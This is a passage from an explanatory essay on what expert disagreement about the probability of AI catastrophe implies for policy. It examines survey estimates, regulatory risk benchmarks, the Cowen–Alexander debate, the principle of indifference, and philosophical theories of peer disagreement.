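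Harford doubts that better numbers would settle much. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been exactly right, but they neglected to consider whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles, and the company's future depended on that. Harford suspects that trading estimates of doom may be a way to avoid harder conversations about how to regulate AI and prevent the worst.

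## The case that even optimistic experts' estimates are high enough to matter

Someone can accept that experts will never agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still think their estimates call for action. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. If a catastrophe killed all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, a 1% chance would mean 82 million expected deaths, about as many as in the Second World War, and a 25% chance would mean two billion. So the least and most worried quarters disagree about how serious the problem is, but neither has given governments a reason to ignore it.

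When the possible loss is large, people already treat 1% as a high probability. In January 2025 astronomers found that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a slightly more than 1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres across and could at worst have destroyed a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued a warning, as it does when an object wider than ten metres passes 1%. Astronomers then tracked the asteroid until they could rule out an impact.

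AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes expert opinion as one of the ten. According to this argument, AI researchers, forecasting experts, AI risk specialists and some social scientists are best placed to judge the risk, and the median members of these groups frequently give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, for example 0.4% to 5%.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) argues from an even weaker premise. He thinks artificial superintelligence will eventually be built, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. In his view, a 1% chance of building something within a decade that humanity might not survive is a "credible near-term risk" that warrants urgent research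 and precautions. He doesn't say which precautions, because he is arguing with people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

Chappell's 1% is the chance of building superintelligence, so it isn't comparable with the survey answers. Someone who accepts it, but gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving superintelligence, gets a 0.1% chance of catastrophe within the decade.

One reader objected that superintelligence is far less than 1% likely in any given decade, and that rapid early progress proves little. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do, and a century passed before engineers built ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still have allowed a 1% chance of continued rapid progress. Another reader started from a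 25% chance of human-level AI within a hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade, and dividing by five to be cautious about the next ten years leaves 0.5%. The reader still found that worrying, but conceded that 25% might be far too high.

A commenter on Hanania's article about the December 2024 survey argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in both cases the aim should be to make the chance hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

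*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety put the chance of extinction in the next decade at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and that nobody answered with anything like one in a sextillion. So they are not multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

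### The experts near zero

The minimum-estimate inference starts from the claim that even the more optimistic credible experts give a non-negligible probability of catastrophe. If "credible experts" means everyone with the relevant credentials, the claim is false. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton, listed at 10–20%, and Yoshua Bengio, listed at 20%. Any standard of expertise in neural networks that includes Hinton and Bengio would also include LeCun.

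Some estimates are lower still. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. At least a tenth of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by 2100 a lower chance than that. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%.

An advocate who calls people with estimates below 1% not credible needs evidence other than their low numbers. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the advocate excludes everyone below 1% and then reports that everyone left gives at least 1%. An optimist could do the same by excluding the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists at 99.9%, and then everyone else above 5%.

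One independent reason to exclude answers of exactly zero is that no evidence could ever move someone who meant zero literally. But most people who typed a zero probably meant "too small to bother with", and counting their answers as very small numbers doesn't restore a minimum of 1%. Removing the zeros also doesn't affect LeCun or Thorstad. Selecting people by how much thought they have given the subject still includes both men, and selecting by forecasting record includes the superforecasters, whose median is the lowest of any large group.

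### Whether the lowest estimate is a lower limit

The inference also assumes that if every credible expert gives at least 1%, governments should act on a probability of at least 1%. This is reasonable if some experts' estimates are too high and others too low, since any average of them lies above the lowest. But if the experts share an error, even the lowest estimate can be too high.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) criticizes how longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now, defend bold claims. He complains that they answer criticism by saying that a claim surely deserves at least a 1% chance, and that 1% is enough given the stakes. But anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as a future dictator named Carol who tortures every living being for a very long time. At most a hundred mutually exclusive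 possibilities can each have a 1% chance, and people can imagine far more than that. Most must therefore have a tiny probability, and anyone who assigns one of them a higher probability has to argue for it.

Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, answered in the comments that he was only explaining how expected value works and that his 1% was an illustration. He also finds the dictator scenario far less credible than the claims he was defending. He seems right about that, but in saying so he concedes Thorstad's main point that people have to argue about which possibilities deserve a 1% probability.

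Thorstad's other criticism has less force here. He notes that longtermists use the move repeatedly, for the size of future populations, for a steep fall in risk after this century and for disputed theories of ethics. If three independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million. But someone who fears for the eight billion people now alive needs none of those claims. AI Impacts' respondents also gave their own estimates, so an advocate who cites them isn't making a number up. If many of them chose 1% because they thought nothing should get less, though, the survey mostly measures how common that reasoning is.

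### The version that survives

The argument is much harder to refute when it speaks of typical experts instead of all of them:

1. About three quarters of surveyed AI researchers give AI catastrophe at least a 1% chance, and the median superforecaster, who belongs to the most optimistic large group, gives extinction about 0.4%.
2. Governments have no independent reason to side with the minority whose estimates are far lower.
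3. A probability of 0.4% or more of harm on that scale is enough to justify serious work on the problem.
4. Therefore governments should do serious work on it.

AI Impacts' wording, which refers to the "median members" of several groups, already comes close to this claim. LeCun's estimate doesn't refute it. Nor does the 0.12% estimate from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial study, who were chosen for their scepticism.

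The weak point is now the claim that governments have no reason to prefer the lower estimates. AI Impacts itself lists the main objection, which is that most of the groups making these estimates have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. It knows of none that has shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead. When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on the forum LessWrong, where many readers worry about AI, one reader was surprised that expert opinion ranked as the least compelling of the ten. Another explained that AI experts had mostly dismissed the prospect of AGI and that their forecasts changed with the wording of the question.

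Grace argues more modestly in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the surveys are useful even if their percentages are poor forecasts, because they show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would have been a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it depends on a guess about what the technology will do.

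Optimists give much higher estimates for smaller disasters than for extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over five times the group's figure for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although superforecasters are usually the more optimistic group. These figures are a good reason to prepare for AI accidents and attacks, but they don't raise anyone's estimate of extinction.

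### What counts as negligible

"Non-negligible" has no agreed definition for AI risk, but regulators have had to define it for other hazards, mostly using yearly probabilities. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about one in 64,000 a year, and the median superforecaster's 0.38% is about one in 20,000.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark for accidents that damage a reactor's core. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the country's large dams, has a similar one in its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2011). Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a limit for accidents with many deaths in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The best-known figure for asteroids is Clark Chapman and David Morrison's 1994 estimate in *Nature* of the chance of an impact that would kill a large part of the world's population.

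| Hazard | Harm | Chance per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Damage to one reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | Benchmark |
| Dam (Bureau of Reclamation) | Failure of one dam | 1 in 10,000 | Benchmark |
| Industrial site (Health and Safety Executive) | One accident with 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Upper limit |
| Asteroid about 2 km wide (Chapman and Morrison) | Death of a large part of humanity | 1 in 1,000,000 | Estimate |
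| AI, median superforecaster, 2022 | Human extinction | about 1 in 20,000 | Estimate |
| AI, median sceptic in the adversarial study | Existential catastrophe | about 1 in 64,000 | Estimate |

In the table, the sceptics' figure is about six times lower than the benchmark for a single dam. But even the deadliest dam failures have killed only a tiny fraction of humanity, and regulators set stricter standards when more people could die. The Bureau of Reclamation also wants the expected loss of life from a dam to stay below 0.001 deaths a year, so a dam whose failure would kill a thousand people should fail no more than once in a million years. Applied to the whole of humanity, the same rule would allow about one chance in eight trillion a year, and even LeCun's 0.01% by 2100 would be millions of times too high. The Bureau did not write the rule for risks to everyone, and no one could show that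 any technology met it at that scale.

A fairer test may be the risk to each individual, which doesn't grow with the number of people who would die together. The Health and Safety Executive considers a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 intolerable for members of the public, and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. Whoever creates a risk between those limits must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about one in 64,000 a year, which is between the limits, so by this standard even their estimate is too high to neglect. A 1% chance by 2100 is about one in 7,700 a year, which would be intolerable.

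Chapman and Morrison's asteroid figure of one in 10,000 per century is about a tenth of the sceptics' estimate for AI, yet in 1998 NASA took on the task of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. The search cost only about four million dollars a year, according to a 2010 report by the US National Research Council. The search is a precedent for governments to fund research and monitoring at the sceptics' level of risk, but not for stopping an industry.

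The claim that a 2% and a 17% risk of catastrophe call for similar policies holds only for some policies. Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk, but its harms, such as delayed medicines, would be as bad as adding two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The pause would be well worth it at 17%, where it removes 8.5 points, but not at 2%, where it removes one. Both estimates do support inexpensive measures such as safety research and independent testing. A reader of the AI Impacts list argued similarly that a 5% estimate means a catastrophe is possible but not likely, and that people need to know whether they face an unlikely threat worth working hard on or a near certainty that calls for drastic steps.

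### Low estimates that assume safeguards

A low estimate of the risk is not an argument against regulation if it is low partly because it assumes regulation. Another comment under Hanania's article suggests that an unknown share of the optimists' estimates depend on the assumption that governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology.

Suppose an expert thinks strong safeguards are 90% likely, and puts the risk at 0.5% with them and 5.5% without. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%, which is 1%. If a minister reads "1%" and decides against safeguards, the risk rises to 5.5% by the expert's own estimate. The minister needed to know the five-point difference between the two cases, which the usual survey question doesn't measure. The Delphi study of late 2025 came closer, because it covered what would happen if organisations and governments carried on as before.

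The optimists whom the L.A. Times described in September 2026 reason this way, since they expect people to test and monitor AI closely enough to prevent disaster. It is less clear how much their low estimates depend on new laws. Some may expect companies to make their products controllable for commercial reasons, so their estimates would stay the same even if governments did nothing. Pessimists make assumptions about policy too. A researcher who puts the risk at 25% may be assuming that companies will keep racing one another, and might say 5% if governments were sure to intervene.

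A low estimate can also come from doubt that AI will ever become powerful enough to threaten everyone. One optimist may think superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Another may be certain that it will arrive and 99% sure that people will control it. Both would put the risk at 1%, but the first should become very worried at the first clear sign of superintelligence, which the second already expected. A commenter on Hanania's article was describing the first kind of case when they argued that much of the chance of survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, and so never cures all diseases either.

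### What people mean by 1%

The argument also relies on the assumption that an expert who answers 1% believes it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. A researcher with such doubts may still enter a small number because zero sounds dogmatic and leaving the answer blank seems rude.

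People can also reach an overall risk they never intended by adding up small probabilities. A reader commenting on From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* dislikes giving zero to any particular story of doom, such as a powerful AI trained towards the wrong goal or a madman who builds a destructive one on purpose, and gets a low percentage by adding the stories together. Ten stories at 0.1% each make 1%. That sum is right if each 0.1% is justified, but if 0.1% is only the smallest number the person feels comfortable writing, a longer list of stories would have produced a higher risk.

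Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Grace's *FAQ* mentions an experiment in which respondents first read examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this effect undermines her survey. To her knowledge, nobody has repeated the experiment, and a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of rare events, also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's.

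She adds in a footnote that many of the 0% and 1% answers might well be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, and correctly notes that this hardly affects the median or the mean. But the minimum-estimate inference starts from the lowest answers, which are the ones that may be too high. A survey could check them by asking everyone who answers 1% or less to choose between options such as one in a hundred, one in ten thousand and one in a million.

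## The case that disagreement shows only that the risk is uncertain

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others thought that people know far too little to estimate it.

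People who decline to estimate the risk seem to be taking a view of the disagreement as well as of AI. The mathematicians and the optimists can read the same research and still be far apart, so the research doesn't settle the matter. The split alone gives an outsider no reason to join either side. A government told that "the experts are divided" learns that the risk is uncertain, but not whether it is large or small.

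Hinton partly holds this view. While defending his 10% estimate, he conceded that nobody can estimate the risk sensibly. He has told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Yet in the BBC interview he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1%. He may mean that 1% implies an unjustified 99% confidence in survival, but his own 10% implies 90% confidence, and he gives no method that supports one figure and excludes the other.

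A Bloomberg article from the same month, summarised by the Greek site Insider.gr, gives "nobody knows" as the best answer to whether AI will kill everyone. Its second-best answer is "probably not", though it describes the odds of catastrophe as still worryingly high. Whether the two answers are consistent depends on what "nobody knows" means.

### What "nobody knows" can mean

Suppose the credible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. One response is to adopt a *middling credence*, a single number between them. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 10%. The geometric mean is about 1.4%, which is 14 times the lowest estimate and a fourteenth of the highest. Someone who settles on either number has still made an estimate, and should act like anyone else who believes it.

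Another response is to *suspend judgement*, which here means neither believing nor disbelieving that a catastrophe will happen, and assigning it no probability. The philosopher Richard Feldman recommends suspending judgement to equally well-informed people who disagree. A forager who suspends judgement about whether a mushroom is poisonous hasn't concluded that it is safe, and she still has to choose whether to eat it or leave it.

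A person can also hold an *imprecise credence*, a state of belief represented by the whole range instead of one number. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so the example here is a ticket that pays £1,000 if a certain volcano erupts this year. Someone whose credence is exactly 5% values the ticket at £50 and would rather have £51. Someone whose credence is 0.1% to 20% would buy the ticket for less than £1 and sell it for more than £200. Between those prices they may have no preference between the ticket and the money, even when an offer rises from £50 to £51.

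A middling credence, suspended judgement and the imprecise credence all differ from treating the risk as zero. The middling credence is above zero, and so is every value in the imprecise credence's range. A person who has suspended judgement hasn't judged how large the risk is. How a government should act on a range is disputed, but no sensible rule lets it act as if the range contained only zero.

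One problem with imprecise credence is deciding where the range should end. The answers in the AI Impacts survey that Kauk used ran from 0% to 100%, so a range that included every researcher would exclude nothing. Evidence could never narrow it either, because a credence of exactly 0% or 100% never moves. If the range were instead 0.1% to 20%, an event ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would raise the ends to about 1% and 71%, by Bayes' rule. A range that evidence can change has to leave some researchers out, so anyone who uses one must say whose estimates are credible, just as people who argue from the lowest estimate must.

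### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

The best-known defence of agnosticism about AI risk comes from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay first published on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2023) points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would bring. He argues that people can predict the short-term effects of radical technologies, though imperfectly, but not the longer-term ones. He therefore declines to argue on their own terms with people who predict a high risk from AI, and recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.

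He also has an explanation for why clever people argue themselves into pessimism. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is easy to tell, while nobody can describe how a whole future society would work. He thinks doom seems more likely to people the longer they talk about it. As an example of what to distrust, he gives a nine-part argument built on eight new concepts from an old internet forum.

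If an argument needs all nine of its parts to be true, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are true is about 4%. Someone who finds each part likely may wrongly conclude that the whole argument is likely too.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply on his blog, Scott Alexander (2023) accused Cowen of going from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it'll be fine", a move Alexander calls the *safe uncertainty fallacy*. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possible readings and tested them on the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

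The estimated risk of AI killing humanity depends on which past events AI is compared to. One view is that the estimate should stay very low without strong evidence, because things hardly ever kill humanity. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture have not done so, which suggests a risk near 0%. By Alexander's count, though, a more intelligent species has replaced its ancestor about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Whether each ancestor died out that way is much less certain than he implies. People who use such comparisons still have to argue about which one fits AI.

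Another reading is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, want to buy uranium, or kill everyone. Alexander replies that these outcomes are not equally likely or equally specific, and that anyone could lower the estimate by adding harmless outcomes to the list.

He also considers the rule that a claim without proof deserves no credence. He says that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

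The reading about many outcomes is closest to what Cowen wrote, and it fails even without assuming that the outcomes are equally likely. If there are a thousand detailed futures, each with a chance of around 0.1%, then every one is unlikely, as he says. But if AI kills everyone in five of them, the risk of extinction is 0.5%, and if it kills everyone in 300, the risk is 30%. Being agnostic about each future gives no information about how many end badly. The nine-part argument has the same limit, because if there are other routes to disaster, the total risk could be higher than the 4% chance for one route.

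Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander neither quotes nor answers. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain about whether it could land, and he answers that nobody can stay on the ground. He expects the unusual safety and technological stability that most Americans alive today have known to end with or without AI. A country that holds back will face radical uncertainty anyway and may get nothing in return. Cowen concludes that uncertainty is no reason to prefer stopping, because stopping is uncertain too. He does not claim that uncertainty makes AI safe.

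That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a halt as free of risk, but it doesn't show that going ahead is better. That depends on how the dangers of the two courses compare. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and thinks AI could prolong American dominance and help with other threats to humanity's survival. But these are predictions about the medium-term effects of a radical technology, and he says no one is good at predicting those. If agnosticism rules out a confident forecast of doom, it also rules out his confidence that the gains will be larger.

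Cowen doesn't treat the danger as zero. His essay supports work on alignment, and he has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and that this vagueness lets Cowen sound open-minded while telling people not to worry. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), a blog post from that May, Cowen asks the worriers for a more convincing case and criticises them for wanting to expand state power over a risk "that is far from certain". Alexander could agree that the risk is far from certain, since he thinks survival is twice as likely as extinction.

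### From "nobody knows" to fifty-fifty

Ignorance can also push an estimate up. Alexander closes with the rule that someone totally uncertain about a yes-or-no question, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" (two words he made up), should say 50%. Anyone with a different number must have a reason for it. This rule is a case of the *principle of indifference*, under which a person with no reason to favour any of *n* possibilities gives each a probability of 1/*n*. The principle works well for a die, whose six faces are alike. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named it in 1921, showed that it can give contradictory probabilities when people can divide the possibilities in more than one way.

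The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possible outcome, gives different estimates of AI risk depending on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 50%. If it is extinction, permanent disempowerment and continued human control, the probability is 67%, because two of the three outcomes are catastrophes. If it has a hundred outcomes and only one is fatal, the probability is 1%. None of these figures uses any evidence about AI.

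Treating ignorance as a 50% probability causes a worse problem when the question includes a date. Suppose someone claims total ignorance and gives a 50% probability to extinction by 2040 and also to extinction by 2050. Extinction by 2050 includes extinction by 2040, so these figures leave no probability of extinction between the two dates. Despite claiming to know nothing, the person is certain that if humanity reaches 2040, it will survive the following decade.

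The principle doesn't rescue someone who starts from a range either. Take again the estimates from 0.1% to 20% and treat every value between them as equally credible. What that means depends on the scale:

| What is spread evenly | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| The percentage, from 0.1% to 20% | 10% |
| The order of magnitude, so that each doubling counts equally | 3.8% |
| The *X* in "1 in *X*", from 5 to 1,000 | 0.5% |

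The highest result is almost twenty times the lowest, although all of them express the same lack of preference between the same two ends.

Alexander's objection to counting the starship's endings therefore also applies to his own 50%, which comes from counting two endings instead of a hundred. He could answer that nobody knows enough about bloxors to divide the question further. But people who understand the sentence "AI will kill everyone" also know that no technology has done so yet, and that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people. Alexander himself doesn't apply the 50% rule to AI, and says his 33% comes from long thought about the question. So the rule doesn't support starting from 50% and asking optimists to argue it down.

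Ignorance alone doesn't show that catastrophe is probable either. If nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligent AI, that is a good reason to reject a confident claim that they can. But it isn't evidence that they will fail, just as the doctors' lack of studies wasn't evidence about how the virus spread. Pessimists who think failure is likely need a further claim, for instance that nearly all the goals such a system might have would leave no room for people, and they have to support it with evidence about AI itself.

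### How likely, and how well founded

In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing, even misleading. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser recount the debate in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014). They argue that anyone can condense a range of probabilities into a single, clearer number by judging how credible each value is and taking the weighted average. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that they sometimes have no such weights, and the table above shows how much can depend on inventing them.

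*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) separates the probability of a claim from the analyst's *confidence* in that probability, meaning how sound a basis the analyst thinks the estimate has. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance with high confidence because careful polling shows an even race, or with low confidence because she hasn't looked into the race at all.

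A claim can be judged very probable and still be reported with low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that it had a military purpose, but they couldn't find the rest of a weapons programme, so Hayden reported low confidence. People who conclude that AI risk must be small because experts have little confidence in their estimates are confusing confidence with probability.

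Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence further. One part is *reliability of evidence*, the extent to which a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst already believed. Standard decision theory gives it no direct role, because a 10% risk has the same expected harm whether the figure was guessed or measured. It matters ethically, since many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone without solid grounds, and Bush declined to bomb the reactor partly for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting AI on the basis of guesses is most persuasive as a point about what justifies coercion. But the same principle can favour caution, as when regulators expect the maker of a new drug to prove that it is safe enough before selling it.

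The *range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible judgements can differ, and it can be broad even when the evidence is good. Detailed climate simulations, for example, give substantially different results depending on the model. In the bin Laden case, asking about the range revealed why the estimates differed, which an average would have hidden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. When Obama asked why, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after recent successes, while he had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence.

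*Responsiveness to new information* is how far an estimate would probably move with more study. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the chance is still 50% for the fair coin, but about 92% for the other coin if every bias seemed equally likely at the start. Obama waited through the winter of 2010–11 while officials tried other ways to learn who lived in the compound. He acted once they had no other ways left to try and further delay risked losing the target. Bush could wait longer because the Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

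Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether practitioners could use these distinctions by giving 223 national security professionals at the National War College scenarios such as a hostage rescue. They varied the stated probability (60% or 75%) and, separately, whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation might change their minds. Each kind of confidence had its own effect on how the professionals judged the proposed action. Although these were short written scenarios and not real decisions, the results suggest that officials can use more than one number about a risk.

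Surveys of AI researchers show the range of their probability estimates, but usually not how far each researcher expects their own estimate to move. Months of argument changed few minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but new evidence might change more. A survey could ask researchers how far from today's estimate they expect to be in two years, in either direction. It should not ask whether they expect to go up or down, because anyone who expects their estimate to rise on balance already has a reason to raise it now.

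## What theories of peer disagreement say about a divided field

Few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed their estimates after hearing one another's arguments, and philosophers disagree about whether they should have. Their debate concerns *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed about a question and equally likely to answer it correctly. According to *conciliationism*, someone who finds that a peer disagrees should move towards the peer's view. According to the *steadfast view*, people may keep their own view, at least if they judged the evidence correctly in the first place.

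### Splitting the difference

The standard example comes from the philosopher David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The diner who got $43 may have calculated correctly, but she would feel just as sure if she hadn't, so she can't give her answer extra weight merely because it is hers.

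Christensen thinks the same holds when the evidence leaves room for judgement. If two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, both should move towards the other's figure.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) defends the *equal weight view*, which holds that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own, by considering what would follow if it were false. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch many races without learning the results, and whenever they disagree, one friend is 70% sure that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would be almost certain that she was the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagreed a hundred times. Optimists and pessimists about AI make the same mistake if they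 decide that the other side has poor judgment because it keeps disagreeing with them.

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and a peer puts it at 50%. If they are equally likely to have judged the evidence correctly, each should give the two figures equal weight, and 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% is about 25%. This halves the pessimist's estimate and multiplies the optimist's by about 25, so the disagreement gives the optimist a reason to take the risk more seriously, not to dismiss it. Other ways of averaging give less than 25%, but every average is above 1%.

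The same applies to a whole field. If all the respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey treated one another as peers and took a plain average of their estimates, they would arrive at the mean, about 18%. That is well above the median, so at least half of them would have to raise their estimates.

But giving opinions equal weight doesn't always mean averaging them. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen describes someone who is inclined to be nearly certain of a claim but lowers her confidence to 92% because she sometimes makes mistakes. A peer, who she supposes reasoned in much the same way, reports 91%. That makes it less likely that she made a mistake, so she should raise her confidence above 92%, even though the average is lower.

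Low estimates of AI risk could behave in the same way. If two researchers think catastrophe is almost impossible, and each says 1% only to allow for their own errors, both have a reason to go below 1% when they learn that they agree. This is another reason the lowest credible estimate isn't a strict lower limit. But the estimate falls here because the optimists agree with each other, not because they disagree with pessimists.

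### Suspending judgement

According to Lougheed (2019), Richard Feldman advises suspending judgement on any belief that a peer disputes. If the experts must suspend judgement about AI catastrophe, and nobody else is entitled to a firmer view, then nobody is entitled to believe either that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't. A minister therefore couldn't use the advice to assume that there will be no catastrophe and so decide not to plan for one, even though it may sound more helpful to people who want to discount the risk.

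The minister's reasoning also assumes that a person can only believe that a catastrophe will happen, disbelieve it or do neither. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 30% both think a catastrophe probably won't happen, so on this model they may not disagree at all, although one estimate is 30 times the other. They disagree about the size of the risk, which is what a government needs to know.

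Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines a disagreement between an atheist and an agnostic. If both suspend judgement about whether God exists, the atheist has adopted the agnostic's position. But a compromise is easy to state in degrees of belief. If the atheist's credence that God exists is 10% and the agnostic's is 50%, they meet at 30%.

When beliefs are measured in degrees, suspending judgement no longer leads to a figure near zero. Kelly follows the convention that perfect agnosticism is a credence of 50%, which is far higher than most AI researchers' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. The minister could instead suspend judgement about a different claim, such as "the risk is at least 1%". But if she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01%, her credence in a catastrophe should be about 1%.

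### When one side has judged the evidence correctly

In a 2005 paper, Kelly argued that when people with the same evidence disagree, what each may reasonably believe typically depends on who judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence about AI supports a 1% chance of catastrophe, a researcher at 1% may stay there and one at 50% should lower their estimate. If it supports 50%, the researcher at 1% should raise theirs. It seems odd that someone who has reasoned well should have to adjust their view toward that of someone who has not.

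Christensen objects that this view would let a diner who divided the bill correctly ignore 17 expert calculators who all got a different answer. He also imagines a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She ought to have the dose checked, even if she later turns out to be in the unaffected 1%. In the same way, a peer's disagreement is a warning that one may have made a mistake, and it deserves attention even when it is a false alarm.

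The steadfast view doesn't help an outsider either. AI optimists and pessimists both think they have judged the evidence correctly, and their disagreement doesn't show which side, if either, has done so.

Kelly later gave up part of his earlier position because of cases like that of a mathematician who, working alone, finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks she should still become less confident, because she can't tell from her own perspective that she is right and they are wrong.

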